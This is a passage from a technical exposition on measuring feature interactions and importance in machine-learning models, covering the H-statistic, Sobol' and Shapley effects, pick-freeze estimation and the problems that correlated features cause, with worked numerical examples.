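Machine-learning practitioners more often measure interactions with the H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed in 2008. It starts from partial dependence, the average output of the model with one or more features held fixed. For a pair, the squared H-statistic compares the joint partial dependence with the sum of the two single ones:

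H²_12 = Var(PD_12 − PD_1 − PD_2) / Var(PD_12)

With independent features, the numerator of H²_12 is the component σ²_12 and the denominator is the lower index L_12. In the running model, H²_12 is 1/3. The statistic is 0 for {1,3} and {2,3} because partial dependence averages over the remaining feature, which removes the three-way interaction.

The different denominator also changes what counts as a strong interaction. Suppose a model contains the term 0.001·x4x5, and x4 and x5 appear nowhere else. All of the variance in their joint partial dependence comes from their interaction, so H² is 1, its maximum, while the superset measure is one millionth. H² measures the share of a pair's effect that comes from interaction, regardless of the effect's size, so ranking pairs by H² can put a negligible interaction first.

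H² cannot exceed 1 when the features are independent, because L_12 includes σ²_12, but it sometimes does in real data. The online textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* explains that this happens when the interaction has a larger variance than the joint partial dependence, which is possible only if the components are correlated.

A second version of the H-statistic measures how strongly a feature interacts with the other features. It subtracts from f the partial dependence on x_j and the partial dependence on all the other features, then divides the variance of the remainder by the variance of f. With independent features, the remainder is the sum of all interactions involving x_j, so this version equals (T_j − L_j)/σ². In the running model, it is 0.4 for both x1 and x2, and 0.2 for x3. Unlike the pairwise version, it includes the three-way interaction.

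### Pure, partial and full effects

The measures described so far differ in whether they count interactions within u and in how much of the interactions between u and other features they count. Fumagalli and colleagues organize them by these differences, using cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the value that a group of players creates among its members. The players are features, and the value of a group u is the variance of the average output given x_u, which equals the lower index L_u when the features are independent.

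The effect of a feature is the increase in value when it is added to a group, and it depends on which features the group already contains. The pure effect of x1 is the increase when no other feature is present, which is L_1 = 1 in the running model. The full effect is the increase when all the others are present, which is σ² − L_23 = 5 − 2 = 3. The partial effect is a weighted average of these increases over all the groups to which x1 could be added.

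The same three versions exist for sets of features. A joint effect treats the set as a single player. An interaction effect subtracts what its members contribute separately. The pure interaction of x1 and x2 is L_12 − L_1 − L_2, which is the component σ²_12. For the full interaction, one makes the same comparison with x3 present throughout:

σ² − L_23 − L_13 + L_3 = 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2

This is the superset measure. The table gives each measure's place in the framework and its value in the running model.

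| | Effect of x1 | Joint effect of {1,2} | Interaction of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | First-order index: 1 | Lower index: 3 | Variance component: 1 |
| Partial | Shapley effect: 11/6 | Shapley generalized value: 3.5 | Shapley interaction index: 1.5 |
| Full | Total index: 3 | Total index: 4 | Superset measure: 2 |

In the two columns for {1,2}, the rows differ only in how they treat x1x2x3. The pure effects leave it out, the partial effects count half of it, and the full effects count all of it. Partial measures other than the Shapley versions use different weights. The pairwise H-statistic belongs with the pure interactions because it is the {1,2} component divided by L_12.

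The framework also shows how many group values are needed to calculate each measure. A pure or full effect of one feature requires two, and a pure or full interaction among s features requires 2^s. An exact partial effect requires all 2^d. For a pair of features in a model with eight, a pure or full interaction requires 4 values, while an exact partial effect requires 256.

Comparing pure and full effects is a quick test for larger interactions. If the pure and full effects of a pair of independent features are equal, no interaction among three or more features includes both of them.

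### The California housing experiment

Fumagalli and colleagues ran this comparison on the California housing data, which describe 20,640 small districts in the 1990 US census. They trained an XGBoost model to predict a district's median house price from eight features, including median income, latitude and longitude. On average, the model explained 83% of the variance in prices. To compute the average output given some of the features, they drew the others from a background sample of 512 districts, regardless of the given features' values.

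Latitude and longitude had strong pure effects. Median income had almost none, so a ranking by first-order index would have put it near the bottom. But income's full effect was large, and its full pairwise interactions were mainly with latitude and longitude. According to these figures, the model uses income mainly in combination with location.

The result depends on the model, however. Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt analyzed a random forest, another method that combines decision trees, trained on the same data. Latitude, longitude and median income had the highest first-order indices. The two analyses are closer on interactions. In the random forest, the pair of latitude and longitude had the highest total interaction index, and the index for median income and latitude was also notably high. The weak effect of income alone is therefore better read as a finding about one XGBoost model than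 as a fact about house prices.

Some of the values that Fumagalli and colleagues report, including the pure interaction between latitude and longitude, are negative and so cannot be variances. The pure interaction of two features is the variance of their joint average output minus the variances of the two single ones, which equals σ²_12 only when the features are independent. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated because California runs from north-west to south-east. The difference then also includes covariances between the effects, which can be negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of the interaction.

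Even a model without interactions can produce a negative value. Let f = x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.5. If one fills in the missing feature independently of the other, as in the housing experiment, each feature alone gives a variance of 1. Together they also give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because they partly cancel. The pure interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The full interaction is also −1, because there are no other features.

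Fumagalli and colleagues interpret the negative value for latitude and longitude as a sign that the two are redundant. The example casts doubt on this, because if the correlation is +0.5 instead, so that x1 and x2 partly duplicate each other, the same calculation gives 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. With this way of filling in features, a negative value can mean that two effects offset each other, and redundant features can have a positive value. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) also finds, in a house-price example, that longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but highly predictive in combination with the remaining features, since the two together determine the exact location. The redundant feature in that example is proximity to the ocean, which the others can replace.

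## Shapley effects: dividing interactions among features

In the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the first-order indices omit the interactions and the total indices count them more than once, so neither set adds up to the variance of 5. Song, Nelson and Staum write in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often report the two indices together because neither deals adequately with interactions. Shares that add up to 5 require a rule for dividing each interaction among the features involved. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

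### The Shapley value

Owen illustrates the rule with an example from the Bank for International Settlements. A, B and C would each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. The problem is how to split the 15 million.

Suppose the three join the team one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in earnings. If they join in the order A, B, C, they receive 4, 5 and 6 million. If the order is reversed, C receives 4 million, B 7 million and A 4 million. The payments depend on the order, so Shapley's rule averages them over all six orders. A gets 4.5 million, B gets 5 million and C gets 5.5 million.

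For d players, let val(u) be what the group u achieves by itself, with val = 0 for the empty group. The Shapley value of player j is

φ_j = the average, over all orders of joining, of val(u ∪ {j}) − val(u)

where u is the group that joined before j. Player j is equally likely to join first, second or in any later place. Each possible size of u therefore has a weight of 1/d in the average, and groups of the same size share that weight equally.

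Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole team.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group without them get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if one adds the values of two games group by group, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

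Dropping an axiom allows other rules. Giving each of the three players a third of the total satisfies every axiom except dummy, because a player who contributed nothing would still get a third. Giving each player the amount they add when the players join in one fixed order violates only symmetry.

Mase and colleagues find symmetry and dummy compelling but additivity "more debatable". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient", and notes that the sum of two games has little meaning in itself. For variance, the sum has a meaning when a model has two outputs. Additivity then requires a feature's share of the sum of the outputs' variances to equal the sum of its shares for each output. Adding two games is different from adding two models. The sum of f and −f is zero everywhere,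 so it has no variance to divide, but adding their games gives each feature twice its share for f.

### Dividing the variance of a model

In *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value* (2014), Owen treated the features as the team and the variance they explain as its output, so val(u) is the lower index L_u. Song and colleagues call the resulting shares Shapley effects. Statisticians had already done something similar for linear regression, averaging a variable's contribution to R² over all orders in which the variables can enter the model. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), Owen and Prieur trace this practice to a book from 1980.

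In the running model, each feature alone explains 1 unit of variance, {1,2} explains 3, {1,3} and {2,3} explain 2 each, and all three features explain 5. The gains in each order are:

| Order of joining | Gain from x1 | Gain from x2 | Gain from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
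| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 11/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 |

The three averages add up to 5, as they must, because the gains in every row do.

With independent features, there is a shorter way to get these numbers. When x_j joins a group, the lower index rises by the components of all sets that the new feature completes. The component σ²_v therefore goes entirely to whichever member of v joins last. In a random order each of the |v| members is equally likely to be last, so each receives σ²_v/|v| on average:

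φ_j = the sum of σ²_u/|u| over all sets u that contain x_j

The Shapley effect of x1 is 11/6, the sum of 1 from its main effect, 1/2 from x1x2 and 1/3 from x1x2x3. The Shapley effect of x3 is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

The axioms give the same formula without averaging over the orders in which features join. In a game where a group earns σ²_v if it includes all of v and nothing otherwise, features outside v get nothing, by the dummy axiom. The members of v are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets σ²_v/|v|. The lower index is the sum of such games, one for each component, so by additivity a feature's Shapley effect is the sum of its shares.

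Shapley effects are the same whether the value of a group is its lower index or its total index. Owen and Prieur credit Song and colleagues with the proof, which also holds for correlated features. Feature x_j adds the same amount to the total index in one order of joining as it adds to the lower index in the reverse order, and the average includes both orders.

### Bounds from the Sobol' indices

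The first-order index L_j, the Shapley effect φ_j and the total index T_j all include the main effect of x_j in full. They differ in the weight they give to each interaction involving x_j, which is 0 in L_j, 1/|u| in φ_j and 1 in T_j. Hence

L_j ≤ φ_j ≤ T_j

An interaction involves at least two features, so its weight in φ_j is at most 1/2. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) therefore tightens the upper bound on φ_j to the midpoint of L_j and T_j. A feature's Shapley effect equals this midpoint only if the feature has no interactions of three or more features. In the running model, the midpoint is 2 for x1 and 1.5 for x3, slightly above their Shapley effects.

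These bounds can be enough to rank features without computing any Shapley effects. The total indices sum to more than σ² when there are interactions, and each k-way interaction adds (k − 1) times its variance to this excess. It adds only (k − 1)/k times its variance to the gap T_j − φ_j for each feature j in it. Since k is at least 2, each gap is at most half the excess. For the cost output of the flood model, the total indices sum to about 1.18 times the variance, so each Shapley effect is at most 0.09 of the variance below its total index. The river's maximal annual flow has a total index of 0.48, so its Shapley effect is between 0.39 and 0.48. No other input has a total index above 0.25, so the flow ranks first.

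The bounds depend on every component being non-negative, and they fail for the team of three. A earns 4 million alone, and the team would lose 4 million without A, so the bounds would require A's share to be exactly 4 million, but it is 4.5 million. Adding and subtracting the group values gives a three-way component of 15 − 9 − 10 − 11 + 4 + 4 + 4 = −3. Components can be negative when features are correlated, but not when features are independent, because the components are then variances.

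### What the shares leave out

A feature's Shapley effect is an average over situations in which the feature contributes different amounts, so it may not equal the contribution in any of them. The Shapley effect of x1 is 11/6, but no row of the table has that gain. Alone, x1 explains 1 unit of variance, and removing it reduces the explained variance by 3 units.

Adding up the shares of individual features does not give the importance of the group. The shares of x1 and x2 add up to 11/3, but the pair explains 3 units alone, and removing it loses 4. If an analyst treats the pair as a single player, its share is 3.5, because the three-way interaction is now split between two players instead of three. The share of x3 then rises from 4/3 to 3/2, although its first-order and total indices have not changed. In a housing model, the share of income could similarly depend on whether latitude and longitude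 count as two features or as one location.

The shares also conceal which features interact. Consider two alternatives to the running model, with the same independent standard normal features:

g = x1 + x2 + x3 + (2/√3)x1x2 + (1/√3)x1x3 + (1/√3)x2x3

h = √(11/6)·x1 + √(11/6)·x2 + √(4/3)·x3

In g, the three pairwise interactions have variances of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and there is no three-way interaction. The Shapley effect of x1 is 1 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 11/6, and that of x3 is 1 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/3. The function h has no interactions, so its Shapley effects are the squared coefficients.

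| Model | Interactions | First-order indices | Shapley effects | Total indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | {1,2} and {1,2,3} | 1, 1, 1 | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 | 3, 3, 2 |
| g | all three pairs | 1, 1, 1 | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 | 8/3, 8/3, 5/3 |
| h | none | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 |

All three models have a variance of 5 and the same Shapley effects, yet removing x1 reduces the explained variance by 3 in f and by only 11/6 in h. First-order indices would show that h is additive, but they cannot distinguish f from g.

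In *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, Rabitti and Borgonovo address this gap with a Shapley measure for sets of features. For a set u, the measure adds up the components of all sets v that contain u, each divided by |v| − |u| + 1. The result lies between the component σ²_u and the superset measure. For all three features together, it is 1 in f and 0 in g, so it separates the two models.

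### Should importance add up?

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) argues that Shapley effects are easy to interpret for ranking because they are never negative and, after division by σ², sum to one, even when features are correlated. They also treat features equally. Adding features in any single order would also divide the variance completely, but the share of x2 in the running model would be 1, 2 or 3 depending on the arbitrary choice of order. Owen considers the Shapley effect a more reasonable allocation than either Sobol' index.

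Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether importance should be allocated in this way at all. Shapley designed his axioms for players in a cooperative game, and they see no reason to expect the importance of features to add up, particularly when features interact. A team has only 15 million francs to pay out, so paying one member more leaves less for the others. The losses from removing different features do not compete in this way. Consider

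f = 3x1x2x3 + 2x4

with independent standard normal features. The product has variance 9 and the last term has variance 4. The Shapley effects are 3 for each of the first three features and 4 for x4, so x4 ranks first. But removing x4 costs 4 units of variance, and removing any of the others costs 9. Someone who has to give up one feature should give up x4, the one with the largest Shapley effect.

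Because Shapley effects must sum to the output variance, a feature's share also depends on how many features it interacts with. In a product of d independent features with mean 0, each feature has a Shapley effect of σ²/d. Each therefore gets half of the variance when there are two features and a tenth when there are ten, although in both cases the other features explain none of the variance without it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* finds the Shapley value "conceptually limited" for non-additive models even when the features are independent.

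Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the value of another is ten times as important. They prefer to measure how much the prediction error rises when a feature is left out, which has a direct meaning and, for squared error, equals the total index of the regression function. But the Shapley value φ_j can also be interpreted, as the average drop in squared prediction error on learning x_j when someone learns the features' values one by one in random order. Owen (2022), in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, similarly describes importance for single predictions as what one learns when a feature's value is revealed. However, few users of a model learn its inputs in random order. Many do have to decide whether to keep collecting a feature, and the rise in error from leaving it out is more relevant to that decision.

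Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection to averaging over all submodels raises the same difficulty. Most subsets of the features predict poorly, and they ask why a feature's contribution to such subsets should matter. In a model with twenty features, half of the weight in each Shapley effect falls on subsets with at most nine of the other nineteen. This weighting is reasonable for measuring how informative a feature is in general, but it has little bearing on a model that will always have all twenty.

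Shares can add up to the total without splitting interactions equally. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) considers the function x1x2² + x3 as all three features move from 0 to 1. The interaction between x1 and x2 adds 1 to the output, and the ordinary Shapley rule gives each feature half. If both features instead increase together in small steps, and each is credited with the changes it causes, x1 gets a third and x2, which is squared, gets two thirds. The paper calls the equal split biased, but this is true only relative to that path. The variance of a model's output over a population involves no such path. Each interaction term of the functional ANOVA averages to zero over any one of its features, so the whole term is lost if any one of them is unknown. For independent features, this makes the equal split a natural choice for anyone who requires the shares to add up.

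## Estimating the measures from model evaluations and from data

The indices can be worked out by hand for the running model, but not for most trained models. Each index is also the average of a short expression in the model's outputs at a few related inputs, so an analyst can estimate it by running the model many times and averaging that expression, without computing any functional ANOVA term. We again assume that the features are independent.

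### Hybrid inputs

The pick-freeze method draws two inputs, x and z, independently from the input distribution. For a feature set u, it forms a hybrid input (x_u, z_−u) by copying the features in u from x and the others from z. With three features and u = {1}, the hybrid is (x1, z2, z3). Because the features are independent, the hybrid follows the same distribution as x and z. With correlated features, it may be a combination that never occurs. *Randomized pick-freeze for sparse Sobol indices estimation in high dimension* (2014) explains that the name comes from the frozen features, which here are those in u. The others are picked anew.

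For the lower index, compare f(x) with f(x_u, z_−u). Once x_u is known, the two outputs are independent, and each has the average E[f | x_u]. Their product therefore averages the square of E[f | x_u]. Averaging over x_u as well gives

E[f(x) · f(x_u, z_−u)] = E[(E[f | x_u])²] = μ² + L_u

because the mean square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The lower index is thus the covariance between the outputs at two inputs that share only x_u.

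For the total index, redraw the features in u and keep the rest. Once x_−u is known, f(x) and f(z_u, x_−u) are two independent draws from the same distribution. Half the mean squared difference between two such draws is their variance, so

T_u = ½ E[(f(x) − f(z_u, x_−u))²]

Hoyt and Owen trace this estimator to a 1999 paper by M. J. W. Jansen. In the running model, redrawing x3 as z3 changes the output by (x3 − z3)(1 + x1x2). The mean square of this change is 2 × 2 = 4, so the total index of x3 is half of that, or 2.

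The superset measure needs 2^|u| hybrids, one for each subset v of u. Each hybrid takes v from x and the rest of u from z, and all of them have the same values outside u. Liu and Owen's formula adds up the outputs with alternating signs, squares the sum and divides by the number of hybrids:

Υ²_u = (1/2^|u|) · E[(the sum of (−1)^(|u|−|v|) · f(x_v, z_u−v, x_−u) over all v contained in u)²]

To see why this works, we can consider each functional ANOVA term f_w separately. If w lacks some feature j of u, the hybrids form pairs that differ only in feature j. f_w has the same value at both members of a pair, and these values enter the sum with opposite signs, so they cancel. If w contains all of u, any two hybrids differ in some feature of w. f_w averages to zero over that feature, so its values at the hybrids are uncorrelated, and their signed sum has a mean square of 2^|u| · σ²_w. Dividing by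 2^|u| leaves σ²_w. Different terms are uncorrelated, so the result is the sum of σ²_w over all sets w that contain u.

For f = x1x2 and u = {1,2}, the signed sum is

x1x2 − x1z2 − z1x2 + z1z2 = (x1 − z1)(x2 − z2)

Each factor has a mean square of 2, so the square of their product averages 4. Dividing by 4 gives 1, the variance of x1x2. In the running model, the signed sum has an extra factor of 1 + x3, which doubles the result to the correct value of 2.

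### The algorithm and its cost

For the first-order and total indices of all d features, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw x and z.
2. Run the model on x, on z and on d hybrids. Hybrid j is x with feature j taken from z, and h_j is its output.
3. Record ½(f(x) − h_j)² for T_j and f(z) · (h_j − f(x)) for L_j.
4. Repeat n times and average each list of records.

The expression for L_j works because hybrid j shares only feature j with z. The product f(z)h_j therefore has mean μ² + L_j, and f(z)f(x) has mean μ².

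Suppose the first draw for the running model is x = (1, 2, 0) and z = (−1, 1, 1). Then f(x) = 5, f(z) = −1 and h_1 = f(−1, 2, 0) = −1. This draw gives estimates of 18 for T_1 and 6 for L_1, while the true values are 3 and 1. Because single draws are this noisy, the number of draws n usually has to be in the thousands.

The same runs also give the total index of every pair. Hybrids j and k differ only in features j and k, so half the mean squared difference between h_j and h_k is T_jk. Owen credits this reuse of runs to a 2002 paper by Andrea Saltelli. Estimating the lower indices of K arbitrary sets takes (K + 1)n runs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), and the number of runs needed for all sets grows as 2^d.

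| Measures | Model runs per draw | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Total indices of all features | d + 1 | 21 |
| First-order indices of all features, total indices of all features and pairs | d + 2 | 22 |
| The same, plus lower indices of all pairs | 2d + 2 | 42 |
| Superset measures of all pairs, by the squared formula | 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Lower indices of all sets | 2^d | 1,048,576 |

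The superset measures of all pairs can be estimated with fewer runs by using Υ²_jk = T_j + T_k − T_jk, which needs only the d + 1 runs for the total indices. The three half-squares combine into (f(x) − h_j)(f(x) − h_k), the product of the changes from redrawing each feature separately. This product can be negative, and for a pair that doesn't interact it is zero only on average, whereas the squared formula gives exactly zero in every draw. Owen compared the two approaches on sets of four features, where the product takes 7 runs per draw and the square takes 16. For the same precision, the product would need 14.7 times as many runs in total as the square for a set with a superset measure of 3.3% of the variance, and 2,710 times as many for one with 0.015%. The product is therefore useful for finding strong pairs among many features, but the square is much better for showing that a pair does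 not interact.

Shapley effects in principle require the lower indices of all 2^d sets. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes two common approaches, one that computes the indices of all subsets and one that samples random orders in which the features join. With independent features, the second approach can take only d + 1 model runs per draw. Each draw switches the features from x to z one at a time, in a random order. After each switch, half the squared difference from f(x) estimates the total index of the features switched so far, and the increase over the previous estimate goes to the feature just switched. The averages over draws converge to the Shapley effects because total and lower indices give the same Shapley effects.

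*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) tested several estimators of the total index on randomly generated functions, varying the input distributions and sampling methods. Jansen's estimator was among three that stayed accurate throughout. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) also uses Jansen's estimator for total indices. For lower indices, it uses a covariance formula that estimates the mean from both sets of outputs. This formula has the smallest variance within a certain class of estimators when n is large.

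### Why small lower indices are hard to estimate

Adding a constant to f changes none of the indices. It doesn't affect Jansen's estimator either, because the constant cancels in the difference, but it doesn't cancel in the product formula for the lower index. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) discusses a test function of three variables with a mean of 27 and a first-order index of 0.0675 for x1. The product f(x) · f(x_u, z_−u) averages 729.0675, so the product estimator has to recover 0.0675 from much larger, noisy values. In an earlier experiment with 256,000 samples, it returned more than twice the true value.

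Multiplying by a difference, as in step 3 above, removes part of this noise. But the other factor, f(z), is still about 27. Owen's correction replaces that factor with a difference too, using a third independent input y:

L_u = E[(f(x) − f(z_u, x_−u)) · (f(x_u, y_−u) − f(y))]

Expanding the product of the two differences gives four terms. Only f(x) · f(x_u, y_−u) involves two inputs with values in common, and it averages μ² + L_u. The other three each average μ², and two of them have a minus sign, so the μ² terms cancel and leave L_u. If the features in u hardly matter, redrawing them hardly changes the output, so both differences are small and so is their product.

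The correction takes four model runs per draw for one set, whereas a single difference takes three. Even with the extra run, it was 4,256 times as efficient on the test function for x1, which accounts for 4.8% of the variance. For x3, which accounts for 76%, it was 267 times as efficient, but subtracting the true mean from both outputs would have been 1,329 times as efficient. These gains are extreme because the function's mean is large. On a product of six variables with a mean of 1, the correction was about 5.5 times as efficient for indices of 1% of the variance and about 0.74 times as efficient for indices of 16.5%. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) calls it particularly effective for indices below about 10%.

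Estimates of a lower index can also be negative. In one of Owen's tests, the plain product formula gave negative estimates in 3.4% of repetitions, with 10,000 draws and a pair of features that accounted for 2.1% of the variance. An average of squares cannot be negative, but it cannot be an unbiased estimate of a lower index either, unless u contains every feature. Owen proved that any square of a combination of outputs includes the interaction among all d features, which the lower index otherwise leaves out.

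### Sampling designs, quasi-random points and confidence intervals

The algorithm above compares all d hybrids with the same point x, which Hoyt and Owen call a radial design. They compare it with two other designs for estimating the sum of the total indices, the numerator of the mean dimension. The naive design draws a new base point for every feature and takes 2dn runs instead of n(d + 1). The winding stairs design changes one feature of the previous input at a time, cycling through the features, and takes dn + 1 runs.

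Reusing runs saves computation, but it also makes errors accumulate. In a radial design, one extreme value of f(x) enters all d comparisons. This does no harm for an additive function, where the naive design wastes about half of its runs. But for a product of d standard normal features, the radial design is only about 3/d as efficient as the naive one, or a tenth as efficient with 30 features. On a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, a version of winding stairs that restarts after every d changes had a lower variance than the radial design in every comparison. The ranking of the designs can reverse when comparing two features, because errors that affect both total indices in the same direction partly cancel in their difference.

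Quasi-random points can also reduce error. They cover the input space more evenly than random points, and Sobol' found them more effective for these indices. For a radial design, each point has 2d coordinates, the first d for x and the rest for z. With suitably randomized quasi-random points, the variance of the estimate falls faster than 1/n, the rate for ordinary random draws. Hoyt and Owen caution that the best design for random draws may not be the best for quasi-random points.

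Confidence intervals are simple to compute for estimates that are averages over independent draws, such as those from Jansen's formula, the superset formula and Owen's correction. The standard error is the standard deviation of the records divided by √n. For the total index of x3 in the running model, the records ½(x3 − z3)²(1 + x1x2)² have a mean of 2 and a variance of 44. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 0.066, which gives a 95% interval of about 2 ± 0.13. Halving its width takes four times as many draws. For an index divided by an estimated variance, the bootstrap can provide an interval by recomputing the ratio many times from resampled draws.

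### A comparison at equal budget

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* tested three approaches on a model of how strongly a material resists deformation. The model has ten inputs, and each approach had about 1,000 model runs:

- pick-freeze, applied to the model directly
- the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST), which varies each input at its own frequency and looks for those frequencies in the output
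- an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, from which one can compute the indices

The emulator's first-order and total indices matched the reference values, which came from FAST with two million runs. With 1,000 runs, FAST was unreliable, especially for total indices. Pick-freeze was fairly reliable but had large uncertainty, as expected, since it needs d + 2 runs per draw and 1,000 runs allow only 83 draws. The emulator was the most accurate method until FAST overtook it at tens of thousands of runs. With about 100,000 runs, the FAST estimates agreed with the reference to two decimal places.

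The test covers only one model, and one input explains about 70% of its variance, so this model may be easier to emulate than most. The result is also more relevant to slow simulators than to machine learning, because a trained model can often make a million predictions quickly, and replacing it with an emulator would then add error for little benefit.

### Models that allow exact computation

The averages have exact formulas for some models and input distributions. The review lists several such emulators, built from products of one-variable functions. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Shapley effects for a type of Gaussian process whose predictions are a sum of functional ANOVA terms.

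A Gaussian process predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. In this type, the similarity for a set of features is the product of one-feature similarities, each adjusted to average zero. The variance component of a set then depends on an entry-by-entry product of matrices, one for each feature in the set. There are still 2^d − 1 sets, but one can add up such products without listing them. For three numbers a, b and c, for example,

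ab + ac + bc = ½[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)]

Newton's identities generalize this to products of any size. Mohammadi and colleagues use them to add up the products for all sets that contain feature j, grouped by size. They then divide each group's sum by the size of its sets and apply the model's weights to get the Shapley effect of feature j. The computation time grows with the square of the number of features. Leaving out the division gives the total index instead.

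A closely related algorithm that explains single predictions took 0.62 seconds with 22 features, while adding up the sets one by one took more than 2,600 seconds. With 25 features, adding up the sets did not finish within five hours, but the algorithm handled 100 features in a few seconds. The results are exact for the fitted model and the assumed distribution of independent features, but they describe the real relationship no more accurately than the model does.

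### Estimation from a fixed data set

All of these methods require a model that one can run on chosen inputs. Sometimes one has only a table of features and outcomes and cannot obtain the outcome for a hybrid. One could train a model on the table and analyze that model, but the estimates may depend on which model is used. The alternative is to find rows that already resemble hybrids.

Rank-based estimators, the subject of *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), estimate the first-order index of x_j by sorting the rows by x_j. Neighbouring rows then have almost the same value of x_j, so with many rows the average product of their outcomes approaches μ² + L_j. The same sample works for all the features.

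The total index of x_j can be estimated from data by pairing each row with the row most similar to it in all features except x_j. The estimator takes half the squared difference between the two outcomes and averages it over the rows, which is Jansen's formula with real data in place of hybrids. Huang and Joseph credit this nearest-neighbour estimator to Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2020), who proved that it converges to the true index as the data set grows. The features may be correlated, because every row is a real observation.

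Real outcomes also contain noise, so two rows with identical features can have different outcomes. The estimator attributes this difference to x_j. In a test on the Ishigami function with 10,000 rows and noise of variance 1, it consistently overestimated the total indices. In the limit of many rows, the total index of x3 would be about 4.4 instead of 3.4. Huang and Joseph corrected the overestimation by estimating the noise variance from rows that are close in all features and subtracting it. The corrected estimate is of the total index of the regression function m, the true average of the outcome given the features, rather than of any trained model.

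When there are many features, even the most similar row may not be very similar. Huang and Joseph therefore select features before measuring their importance. Their method, called FIRST, works in three stages:

1. Starting with no features, add the one that most increases the estimated explained variance, and repeat until no feature increases it.
2. Estimate the total indices using only the selected features, drop any feature with an estimate of zero, and repeat until all are positive.
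3. Report the remaining total indices, and give every other feature a score of zero.

Selection also changes what the scores mean. Huang and Joseph consider an outcome x1 + x2 and a third feature, x3, that has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. With all three features in the data, the total index of x2 is 9.5% of the variance, because x3 can largely replace it. Without x3, the index is 50%. They prefer the second figure, but someone deciding whether to stop collecting x2 while keeping x3 would need the first.

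The tests of FIRST used simulated data sets of 1,000 noisy rows. With 1,000 features, it selected exactly the three relevant features of the Ishigami function in all 100 runs, taking about two minutes per run. On a function with five relevant features, it selected exactly those in 99% of runs when the features were independent, but in only 58% when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. In a ten-feature version with the same correlation, it succeeded in about half of the runs, while the competing methods never did. Two competitors, one based on random forests and one on kernels, did slightly better on a third function with extreme values.

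FIRST also performs well on real data, though the results are less striking. When predicting the age of 4,177 abalones (a kind of shellfish) from eight measurements, it dropped only height. A random forest trained on the other seven features had a mean squared error of 4.59, compared with 4.61 for all eight, and no other subset did better. The three features with the largest total indices were also the three whose removal increased the forest's error most. In a data set of 215 meat samples with 100 spectral measurements each, FIRST typically kept four measurements, with no loss of accuracy in the median run.

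The first stage has a weakness that these tests do not reveal. If the outcome is the pure interaction x1x2, the search stops before adding either feature, apart from chance fluctuations, and both get a score of zero. In the Ishigami function, x3 also has no effect alone, but the search finds it because its partner x1 does have one. Once the search has added x1, adding x3 increases the explained variance.

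FIRST is available as an R package. Iooss, Da Veiga and colleagues (2025) document a larger R package, `sensitivity`, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures*. The package accepts any model with a prediction function and includes Jansen's estimator (`soboljansen`), Owen's correction (`sobolowen`), the squared superset formula for pairs (`sobolTIIlo`) and Shapley effects from random orders (`shapleyPermRand`). For a fixed data set, `shapleysobol_knn` estimates Shapley effects and Sobol' indices from nearest neighbours, with bootstrap confidence intervals.

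## Correlated features

The nearest-neighbour estimators in the previous section work with correlated features, but most of the theory behind the indices assumes independence. A two-feature model is enough to see what changes:

f = x1 + x2

Here x1 and x2 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The output's variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8.

### What breaks

Given x1, the average of x2 is 0.9x1, so E[f | x1] = 1.9x1. The lower index of x1 is the variance of this average, 1.9² = 3.61, or 95% of the output variance. Given x2, the variance of x1 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the total index of x1 is 0.19, or 5%. The indices of x2 are the same. With independent features the lower index cannot exceed the total index, but here it is nineteen times as large. The two lower indices add up to 190% of the variance and the two total indices to 10%, so the inequalities for these sums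 also fail.

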